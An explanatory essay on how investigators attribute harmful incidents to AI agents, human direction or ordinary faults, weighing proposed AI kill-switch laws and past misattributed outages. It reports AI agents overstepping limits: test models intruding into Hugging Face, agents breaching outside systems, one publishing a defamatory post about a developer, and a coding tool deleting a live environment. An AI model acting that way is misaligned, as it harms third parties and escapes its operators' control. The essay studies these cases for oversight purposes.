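# How investigators tell whether an AI, a person or an ordinary fault caused a harmful incident

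## The three possible causes and why speed matters

When a computer system breaks down or an intruder gets into it, investigators have to work out why. Their conclusion is called an attribution, which is a reasoned judgement about who or what caused the incident, given with a stated degree of confidence. For a long time the possible causes were people and faults. AI systems that can act on networks by themselves are now a third. Legislators have proposed powers to shut such systems down in an emergency, perhaps before anyone knows whether AI is to blame.

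On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent had run the intrusion "end to end". The company had a record of more than 17,000 events from the attack and had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent was responsible or which model the agent ran on. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, said that its own models had done it during an internal test.

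In those five days an outsider could reasonably have suspected a criminal gang or a foreign state with a capable AI tool. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had not thought of a company like OpenAI, and later said in an interview, "we think about nation states, we think about hacker groups" (quoted in Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*).

### Agents, operators, providers and logs

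An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal through many steps without a person choosing each one. It can change things outside the conversation only through its tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account. The operator is the person or organisation that launched the agent and set its task. The provider is the company that runs the model and holds the account and usage records. One company can be both, as OpenAI was in July 2026.

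A log is a time-stamped record of events that software writes as it runs. After an agent does harm, the victim has logs of what the agent did: commands, network traffic and files opened. The model's provider has logs of what went into the model and what came out, with the time, a session identifier and the customer's account. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that neither party alone can trace the harm to an account, because the victim never sees the calls to the model and the provider never sees what the agent does in the outside world. If the operator runs the model on its own hardware, no outside company has logs of the model's inputs and outputs.

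### Three candidate causes

An unsanctioned AI action is a harmful act by an AI agent that no person ordered or approved. In human-directed AI use, a person chooses the harmful goal and AI carries out some or all of the steps. A mundane fault is a software bug, a configuration error, an equipment failure or a human mistake, with no attacker involved.

How likely each cause is depends a great deal on the symptom. One example is a telephone network going down. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), covers 188 major incidents from that year. System failures caused 113 of them (60%), human errors 35 (19%), natural events such as storms and floods 25 (13%), and malicious action 15 (8%). An official who knew only that a network had failed should therefore have started from odds of more than ten to one against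 an attacker. Switching off a computer would not have stopped most of the malicious incidents either, since the top causes of lost service among them were arson, cable cutting and cable theft. These figures cover only the larger incidents in one industry, in a year when AI agents were far weaker than they are now, so I would not apply the exact odds to 2026.

An ordinary fault is an unlikely cause of an intrusion, so investigators usually need to establish whether a person directed the AI. The public tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which AI use was stated or credibly suspected. AI assisted a human in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran on its own in 25. These categories measure how much of the work the AI did, not whether anyone intended the attack. In November 2026, Google described an attack that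 hackers had run with a system called exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system may have carried out every step, but the case counts as human-directed use because people started it in order to attack.

Agents also cause harm when no attack is involved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses 695 documented incidents with deployed AI agents from two public databases to classify how things go wrong between people and the agents working for them. Neither this collection nor the tracker shows how often such incidents happen, because both include only incidents that someone noticed and wrote up.

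### Real incidents mix the causes

The Hugging Face intrusion had a mixture of causes. People at OpenAI chose to run a test of hacking ability and to reduce the models' safeguards for it, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts the episode as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". It also mentions that heavy activity by agents had caused an earlier outage of an internal software server, on 4 July. That outage would have looked like an ordinary overload to a technician who examined only the server.

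Other companies' cases combine a human mistake with an AI action. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* reports that one of Meta's models breached another organisation's systems during an evaluation, after a misconfiguration had given it internet access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attributed three incidents of its own to a misunderstanding with outside evaluation partners. In one of them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, a software package from the exercise ran on fifteen real computers whose owners were not involved in the test.

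The person who launched an agent may also not be the one who gave it the harmful instruction. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to, without the owner's knowledge. An investigator who traced that agent's account would find the owner, who was the victim.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) deals with such mixtures by looking for several contributing factors: how developers built the system, the context it worked in (including the tools it had), and the error in the agent's own processing that came just before the harm. The error arises from the other two factors. This approach is sensible for learning lessons afterwards, but somebody who has to stop the harm today needs to know which of the contributing causes is still at work.

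### Four questions in one word

People who ask for an attribution may want any of four things:

1. What happened, technically?
2. Which system did it?
3. Who launched that system?
4. Did anyone intend the harm?

The division adapts an older one. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman. The man at the keyboard is in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose head is friendly with a Russian intelligence officer. Investigators could correctly identify the Arkansas computer and still know almost nothing about who was responsible.

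AI agents complicate this scheme in two ways. First, there may be no person at the computer during the incident, because the operator may have started the agent days earlier for a different task. Second, hostile-looking behaviour is weaker evidence of a hostile person than it used to be. In Lin's account, attribution usually begins once investigators have decided that an incident was foul play, and they often presume malice because the behaviour so strongly suggests it. At Hugging Face, the intruder harvested credentials, moved from one cluster of machines to another and produced decoy activity. Most analysts would presume malice from that. Yet The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that after OpenAI came forward, Delangue said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on the company's part.

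On 16 July Hugging Face could identify the system as an agent framework, apparently built on a tool for security research, but could not name the model or say who launched the agent or why. It could rule out an ordinary fault on its own side as the whole explanation. It could not tell whether the AI had taken unsanctioned action or a person had directed it, because the two can leave the same traces on the victim's machines and differ in what the operator asked for.

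Chocron and colleagues give a more ordinary example of the same difficulty. A badly configured price-monitoring agent floods another company's servers with requests. The company can see the traffic but can't tell from it which account is responsible or whether the operator meant harm.

### Why an emergency halt puts this under time pressure

A prosecutor or a historian can tolerate a slow answer, but a decision on an emergency halt can't wait as long. An emergency halt is an order to stop some or all AI systems quickly, ranging from one workload to a whole class of models.

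Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed powers to shut down AI systems. The US AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced the bill a week after the Hugging Face disclosure. In Britain, a clause published as *Alex Sobel's amendment* (ControlAI) would let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The British government rejected the idea in September 2026, saying the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*).

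A halt aimed at AI helps only if AI is causing the harm or spreading it. A crude model makes the trade-off plainer. Let *p* be the probability that AI is doing so, *H* the further damage that a halt would prevent in that case, and *C* the cost of the halt itself. Then halting is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Investigation gives a better estimate of *p*, but *H* usually shrinks in the meantime because no order can prevent damage that has already happened. A decision-maker who waits for certainty may get it too late for it to be useful.

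The model also overstates the benefit of a halt, because it assumes that the order reaches the right system. Hugging Face did not know whether its intruder ran on a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Cutting off the big providers' customers might have stopped an intruder using a commercial model, but it would not have affected one using an open-weight model. In fact, the intruder ran on models that OpenAI was testing internally, including a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so an order covering only public services could have missed them.

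*C* is not small either. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the worry about continuity for businesses that depend on the models. Defenders depend on them too. Hugging Face used AI to help detect its intruder, and AI agents to analyze the attack log in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected. A halt broad enough to include the defenders' own tools would have slowed the investigation.

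Lin writes that to mitigate an ongoing harm, a victim must identify its mechanism quickly and correctly. Agents make it harder to do both. Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods can solve individual cases by combining platform records, infrastructure logs, payment trails and legal process. But they are concerned about the pace, because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, while agents can generate new incidents at machine speed.

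A system can be halted before every question about the incident is settled. Whoever stops it needs to know which system it is and that it is doing the damage. Who launched it matters if that person could start it again, and intent matters mostly for later decisions, such as punishment or compensation. The proposed laws don't separate these questions so clearly. TechRepublic lists loss of control and "unintended conduct" above a certain level of harm among the incidents that would allow an order under the American bill, and establishing that conduct was unintended means settling the question of intent. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), the sponsor of the British clause spoke of acting on "sufficient evidence" that things will go wrong, without specifying how much evidence is sufficient. People disagree about whether a halt should wait until the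 cause is known.

### Where evidence can come from

How well investigators can tell the causes apart, and how fast, is largely an empirical matter. The relevant evidence lies scattered across several fields:

- Past outages that people first took for attacks could show how often an early guess goes wrong, and how long the correction takes.
- Market disruptions such as the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge and recovery in US share prices, could show how hard it is to find a cause among many automated systems reacting to one another.
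- Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, could show how far damage can run beyond what an author meant.
- The ordinary practice of cyber attribution could show how investigators get from a machine to a named party, and where the time goes.
- Traces at the victim could reveal that an agent was at work, though perhaps not who sent it.
- Providers' records could show what the operator asked for, which is about as close to direct evidence of intent as an investigator is likely to get.
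- The July 2026 incident could show what becomes visible once the victim's evidence and the provider's evidence come together.
- Tests of analysts' methods could show whether structured ways of weighing rival explanations make people more accurate.
- Exercises with officials could show what decision-makers do when they have to act and the cause is still unknown.

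## Why "the AI acted on its own" has no sharp boundary

An AI action counts as unsanctioned if no person ordered or approved it, but people can order or approve an action to varying degrees. An operator can set a broad goal and leave the details to the agent, approve a plan without reading it, or turn off the setting that makes the agent ask for approval. Because a person is partly involved in each case, investigators who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the AI acted on its own.

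### Six questions in one phrase

The phrase runs together at least six questions:

1. Who launched the system?
2. Who chose the goal?
3. Who chose the means?
4. Did the act break an instruction, or only an expectation that nobody had stated?
5. Could a person have stepped in?
6. Did the system have any indication that the act was out of bounds?

Whether an AI acted on its own can have an intermediate answer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, and allows that user to be another AI agent. In the paper's example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot calls on a specialised medical agent. The medical agent is responding to a request from software, although a person started the process.

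An agent's goal can come from several sources. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the inputs that may steer an agent at any moment: a standing instruction from one party, a request from another, text the model itself has generated, and output from tools, sensors and other agents. The agent nearly always chooses some of the means, since an operator who wanted to specify every step would have little need for an agent. People's opportunities to step in also vary. A person may have a stop button but be asleep, or may receive so many approval requests that they click yes to all of them.

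Whether an AI system "knew" anything is disputed. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models, which generate text one fragment at a time according to probabilities, cannot have the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. Investigators can ask the narrower question of whether the agent's instructions or working notes at the time marked the act as forbidden. The agent's later account of itself is weak evidence of this. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls such accounts "a post-hoc mirage" and argues for relying only on records captured by the surrounding infrastructure as events happened.

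The goal, the choice of target and the actions in an incident can come from different sources. In the espionage campaign GTG-1002, people chose the targets and Anthropic's Claude did most of the hacking. When Claude models broke into real organisations during tests, people had set the exercise but had not chosen those victims. The agent that deleted its owner's mail server was pursuing a goal set by someone other than its owner.

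### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long graded automation by degree instead of treating it as all or nothing. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. It also cites the SAE levels of driving automation as a scale that regulation can be based on.

The five levels that Feng and colleagues propose for AI agents depend on what remains for the user to do:

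- As an *operator*, the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps when called.
- As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives advice while the agent leads.
- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential.
- As an *observer*, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

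Feng and colleagues hold the model, its tools and the user's request constant across all five levels. This supports their main claim that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to carry out an intended action. Agency therefore depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

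The scale is better for describing how somebody built an agent than for describing an incident, because a user's role can change from one hour to the next and the scale leaves out who chose the goal and whether the act broke a rule. Neighbouring levels can also carry much the same risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn its own revenue once a user clicks to approve, which is hardly safer than one that needs no click.

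The scales also don't share a vocabulary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several. On the scale by Morris and colleagues, the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when a human calls on it. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the human is the consultant at level 3 and the AI takes the lead. An incident report that said only "consultant level" could refer to either level.

### The MJ Rathbun case

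Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account on the code-sharing site GitHub offered the project a small performance improvement. The account belonged to an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request, and the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). An apology later appeared on the same blog.

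The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh reproduced the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his site, The Shamblog. The operator admitted launching the agent as a "social experiment", telling it to fix bugs in scientific software and blog frequently, and supervising it very little. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which, given the lines around it, is probably missing a "not". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

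The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", along with a rule against being "an asshole". It did not mention attacking anybody. The file also contained an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. So even an honest operator could not have said how much of the agent's personality a person had chosen.

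Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the piece without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. Part of his evidence is a timeline he had published earlier, in The Shamblog's *Forensics and More Fallout*. It shows that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence against a human impostor but much weaker evidence against a directing operator, who could have sent one message at any point and left the agent to run. On that question, Shambaugh had to rely on the operator's own account, the agent's comments and apology, and the lack of an obvious motive. He had no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub. Gizmodo also noted that a post titled "Today's Topic", published before the attack, looked like a template for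 a person or an AI to fill in.

### The AWS and Kiro dispute

The second case involves Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and its coding tool Kiro, which can change live systems. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December 2025. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system went down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers both this account and Amazon's reply.

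Amazon called the cause "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customers contacted it about this. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The *Financial Times* also reported that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. Amazon has since made that approval mandatory for access to live systems.

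| | MJ Rathbun | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Who launched it? | The operator, who then had it schedule its own activity | AWS engineers |
| Who chose the goal? | The operator chose fixing bugs; the agent chose the attack, if the operator is truthful | The engineers, who wanted certain changes made |
| Who chose the means? | The agent, using a blog the operator had told it to keep | Kiro, in the *Financial Times* account; Amazon's statement is silent on this |
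| Instruction or expectation? | Both: one line in its file arguably forbade the attack, while others encouraged combativeness | An unstated expectation, as far as anyone has disclosed |
| Could a person have stepped in? | Yes, at any time, but the operator had told it not to ask | Yes, at an approval step; the public accounts don't settle why none stopped the deletion |
| Any indication it was out of bounds? | The rule in its file; the apology came only afterwards | None disclosed |

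The two sides of the Kiro dispute disagree less about the facts than about which row of the table matters. Amazon stresses permissions and the *Financial Times* stresses the choice of means, and both can be right. Amazon argues that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual change. That is true of the permissions, but neither Amazon's argument nor the newspaper's sources establish whether a human engineer with the same access would have deleted the environment. Amazon also has an interest in the answer because it sells Kiro, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous.

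According to an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, Kiro made "unauthorized changes" (OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026)). In the *Financial Times* account, however, engineers had allowed the tool to make changes. The same event can therefore count as an AI incident in a public database and as a user error in a company's own records, which is a reason to be careful with totals from either.

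Labels can change inside a company too. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a later run of outages. CNBC reported that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said only one of those incidents involved AI, and that the cause was unrelated to AI.

### Blaming nobody, or the nearest person

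Philosophers noticed the underlying problem well before language models. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by supplying a manual that explains what to expect. For example, the user is at fault if a candle burns down the house, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

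This arrangement fails when a machine learns while in use. In one of Matthias's examples, an office lift adapts to traffic in the building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and the users never controlled it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of their actions.

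How far the responsibility gap applies to AI agents depends on what an operator could have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies it to them, arguing that no user, developer or deployer has complete control. But responsibility for employees and contractors doesn't require complete control. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) draws on the law on people who act on another's behalf, and concludes that whoever delegates to an agent stays responsible for its foreseeable actions. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling the lift without a proper warning. These arguments narrow the gap a good deal. Nobody could have predicted the attack on Shambaugh specifically, but some public row was a foreseeable result of telling an agent not to stand down, giving it a blog and declining to read what it wrote.

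Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, except that the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. Within two weeks of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the accident was blamed on "human error" in a headline. The operators had shut off pumps they should have left running, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored a recurring blockage that helped start the accident.

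Elish's account of aircraft autopilots fits the Kiro case more closely. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed control to a confused crew, and the plane crashed. Officially, the pilot was the only component that could have failed. A coding tool that asks permission by default puts its user in a similar position, because any damage must mean that somebody gave permission or configured the tool badly.

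Early accounts are the most prone to this error. Elish expects crumple zones to form immediately after a well-publicised accident. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a police chief soon suggested that the backup driver might face charges and that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, a preliminary federal report described failures in the car's software. By contrast, the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine became public almost two years after the first one, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A claim of "user error" on the first day therefore deserves less weight than the same finding after an investigation.

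Blaming the AI can be just as convenient. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* uses Elish's phrase for situations where blame shifts from people to an agent that can't bear it, which is nearly the reverse of her cases. The paper proposes holding the humans who configure the system responsible and making firms liable whether or not they were at fault.

### What the law means by intent

American computer-crime law depends heavily on a person's state of mind. In September 2026 the Associated Press asked former prosecutors and other lawyers whether AI companies could face charges for break-ins their models carried out during testing. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer without authorisation, and refers several times to acting "knowingly" or "intentionally".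 Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, saw no indication that any company had told its agents to enter another network. Raj thought that even if an agent "may intentionally be doing something", that intention would be hard to attribute to the company.

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime chief in Los Angeles, said that prosecutors have statutes they could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Such a case would focus on what the company knew beforehand and which safeguards it had in place, rather than on what the agent was doing. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, seemed to favour a narrower approach when he told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act".

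Prosecutors could decline a case because no person intended the harm, and investigators would learn very little from that decision about how far the AI had acted by itself.

### Dropping the label, or keeping a rough line

Investigators could stop saying that an AI acted on its own and instead report the answers to the six questions separately, each with its own degree of confidence. This is clearly better for the written record, because an investigator can report being sure who launched an agent without knowing who chose its goal. It also makes disputes like the one over Kiro easier to settle, because the parties have to say which answer they contest. The drawback is that six graded answers don't amount to a decision, so legislators who want a rule for shutting systems down still have to draw a line somewhere.

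The other response is that a rough line is good enough if it sorts cases by what to do about them. Many vague terms still have clear cases on either side. For an emergency halt, the useful criterion is whether stopping the person would stop the harm, regardless of intent. If it would, the authorities can act against the person or the account and leave other AI systems alone, but if it wouldn't, they have to stop the system itself.

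The MJ Rathbun case shows that this criterion works only when the person can be reached. For days, nobody outside knew who the agent's operator was, so "stop the person" was correct in theory, but they could not act on it. The account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. The criterion does not help in the Kiro case, because once the environment was gone, stopping the engineer or the tool would not have brought it back.

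Agents that outlast their operators are the hardest to classify. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an owner may die while the agent continues to operate, or may hide behind shell companies or decentralised networks. Suppose a criminal launches an agent to attack hospitals and is arrested the next day, but the agent keeps running. This is clearly human-directed use if judged by intent, but the halt criterion groups it with agents that nobody directed, because the arrest does not stop the agent. The Morris worm of 1988 likewise kept spreading after its author had lost control of it.

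That result would be absurd for assigning blame, but it is correct for deciding on a halt, so investigators should keep separate records of who wanted the harm and what is keeping it going. An ownerless agent still needs a computer to run on and a model to call. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can cut it off, or the account may run out of money. If it runs an open-weight model on rented or stolen machines, somebody has to find the machines to stop it.

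## Outages first taken for attacks that proved to be faults

Engineers and officials have several times suspected or announced an attack when the cause was an equipment or software failure. Some corrected the mistake within hours, while others took weeks or months.

### The 2003 blackout and the Blaster worm

About 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost electricity shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, according to the investigators' interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003).

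The Blaster worm began spreading between Windows computers three days before the blackout of August 14, 2003. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes speculation that the worm had triggered the blackout or made it worse. According to Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*, the theory gained credence after journalists revealed that another worm, Slammer, had affected two systems earlier that year at a nuclear plant owned by FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout began. *Did Blaster worm play a role in August 14 blackout?* reports that weeks afterward, the US Energy Department's chief of staff said the department had not ruled out any scenario. The FBI dismissed a claim of responsibility attributed to al-Qaeda.

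The order in which FirstEnergy's computers failed looked suspicious too. The alarm software in the control room stopped at 2:14 p.m., and several remote consoles failed six minutes later. The main server failed at 2:41 and its backup at 2:54. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Internet Worms and Critical Infrastructure* that this sounded like a worm spreading through the company's machines.

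In fact, the alarm software had a bug. Two processes gained permission to change the same data at the same moment, an error called a race condition, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Unprocessed events piled up until the server failed, and the backup took over and failed too. Nobody in the control room knew that the alarms had stopped working. Three high-voltage lines sagged into untrimmed trees and shut off, but the operators trusted their out-of-date screens and discounted phone calls warning that conditions were getting worse.

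Blaster could not have infected the alarm system, which didn't run on Windows, but the system's maker, GE Energy, did not immediately rule out a role for the worm. Its engineers went through about a million lines of code. They reproduced the crash only after deliberately slowing the program down, because the two processes had to collide within milliseconds. The Register dates the discovery to about eight weeks after the blackout. A US-Canadian task force published its final report in April 2004 and mostly blamed FirstEnergy's communications, training and tree-trimming.

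Eight years after the blackout, the antivirus entrepreneur Eugene Kaspersky said in an interview quoted in Scientific American's *Expert* that he was still "pretty sure" a virus had caused it.

### Cloudflare's on-and-off failure

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. At 11:28 UTC on 18 November 2025, visitors to many of those sites began to see error pages. Cloudflare's engineers suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic.

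Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack for three reasons. The network kept recovering for a while and then failing again, which Cloudflare (2025) calls very unusual for an internal error. The company's public status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, went down at the same time. This was a coincidence, but it led some of the team to think an attacker was targeting both. Staff in the internal chat also feared that a recent series of large traffic floods from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices, had resumed.

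The real cause was a change Cloudflare had made to a database's permissions at 11:05. A query to that database builds a file of the traits that Cloudflare uses to tell bots from people. After the change, the query also picked up a second set of tables, which filled the file with duplicates. The software that handles traffic normally used about 60 traits and could load at most 200, so the oversized file crashed it. The database rebuilt the file every five minutes, but the new permissions had reached only some of its machines. Each new file was good or bad depending on which machine had run the query, so the network kept recovering and failing as the files changed.

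At 13:05, before they were confident of the cause, the engineers reduced the damage by moving two services to an earlier version of the failing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was to blame. They stopped new copies of it going out at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

The monitoring company ThousandEyes observed from outside Cloudflare that servers were failing to process requests while network connections were working (ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025)). This was evidence against a clogged network, but it did not rule out an attack, because a flood of traffic can also overload servers.

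An outsider could not have ruled out AI either, because the websites would have failed in the same way if an AI agent had made that permissions change without approval. Cloudflare could trace the failure to its own work because it knew what it had changed and when.

### A login from Russia

In June 2011 Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the control system of a small water district in Illinois, was on holiday in Russia. When the district phoned him for advice, he logged in remotely and looked at some data, but did not mention where he was. Five months later one of the district's pumps burned out. On 8 November a repairman looked through the system's logs and found a Russian internet address next to Mimlitz's username.

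The district reported this to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as a precaution, and the information reached the state's fusion center, where state and federal agencies pool intelligence. On 10 November the center issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", in which it blamed an intruder from Russia for switching the control system on and off until the pump burned out. According to *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* (Zetter, 2011), whoever wrote the report assumed that hackers had stolen Mimlitz's password, and nobody from the center called him to check. A security consultant passed the contents to reporters, some of whom compared the case to Stuxnet, the malicious program that had targeted Iranian centrifuges.

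The Department of Homeland Security was more careful, and its spokesman told reporters that there was no "credible corroborated data" of a risk to infrastructure (Christian Science Monitor's *Cyberattack on Illinois water utility may confirm Stuxnet warnings*). The department's team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, learned of the report on 16 November and sent people to the site. A week later it announced that neither it nor the FBI had found evidence of an intrusion (ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011)).

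Investigators had by then spent nearly four hours with Mimlitz, who told the Associated Press (2011) that a quick phone call would have "defused the whole thing". He attributed the remote-access "glitches" that the fusion center had linked to an intruder to an old computer that another contractor had modified badly. ICS-CERT was still working out why the pump had failed when it ruled out a break-in. Mimlitz said the logs indicated an electrical or mechanical failure.

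### The Oldsmar case, which nobody settled

On 5 February 2021, a worker at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported watching somebody remotely raise the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, from 100 parts per million to 11,000. The worker immediately changed it back. Three days later, the county sheriff announced an attack. Connecticut Public (2021) reported that the sheriff thought it was clearly the act of someone trying to harm others. On 16 February, the mayor told the city council, "We were breached, there's no question" (quoted by ProPublica).

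The evidence for an attack on the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, was thin. Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, said detectives had learned that five of the plant's computers allowed remote access for a consultant, and assumed that an attacker had used it (Tampa Bay Times, *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says*, 2023). The water industry's information-sharing centre suggested early on that an operator might have made a typing error (CyberScoop, *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*). Someone who typed 110 but left two old zeros after it would have entered 11,000.

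In 2023 Braithwaite called the incident a "non-event" and said the FBI had told him that the worker who reported the change had probably caused it by accident. The FBI itself said only that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident, which does not rule one out. Braithwaite's account is second-hand, and the worker reported that somebody else made the change. The sheriff's office still had the case open in April 2023.

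The official advisory on the case now contains both positions. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the original *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021) six days after the incident, and it stated as fact that "unidentified cyber actors" had gained access. A later version includes the FBI's sentence expressing doubt but still opens with the same assertion. Its list of revisions ends at 12 February 2021, so readers can't tell when the FBI's sentence was added.

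By then the Oldsmar story was helping people win support for cybersecurity funding and rules, so few had much reason to re-examine the cause. CyberScoop reports that CISA's director cited the incident at a budget hearing in support of a $1 billion grant programme, and that an EPA official cited it when announcing new rules. Braithwaite said that city managers in the area thanked him for months because requests for cybersecurity money had become an "absolute yes".

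### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost all power on their mainland grids just after 12:30 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. People immediately speculated about a cyberattack. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, provisionally ruled one out the next day, but a judge at the National Court opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. The Spanish government's report in June also found no sign of a cyberattack.

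The grid had failed to control its voltage. Generators disconnect automatically to protect themselves when the voltage gets too high. Some of them also help hold the voltage down, so losing them can push it higher and cause more to disconnect. In Spain, wind and solar plants producing more than 2.5 gigawatts suddenly disconnected, according to Power Peak Digest.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. The panel's first report, *28 April Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2025), came out in October and established the sequence of events. The final report (ENTSO-E, 2026), published on 20 March 2026, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how operators regulated voltage. With no attacker to blame, people argued about energy policy. The Citizen's *‘Perfect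 storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a dispute over whether Spain depended too heavily on renewables.

### How long the answers took

| Outage | Length of the disruption | Time to a reliable answer about an attack | Time to the fullest account of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
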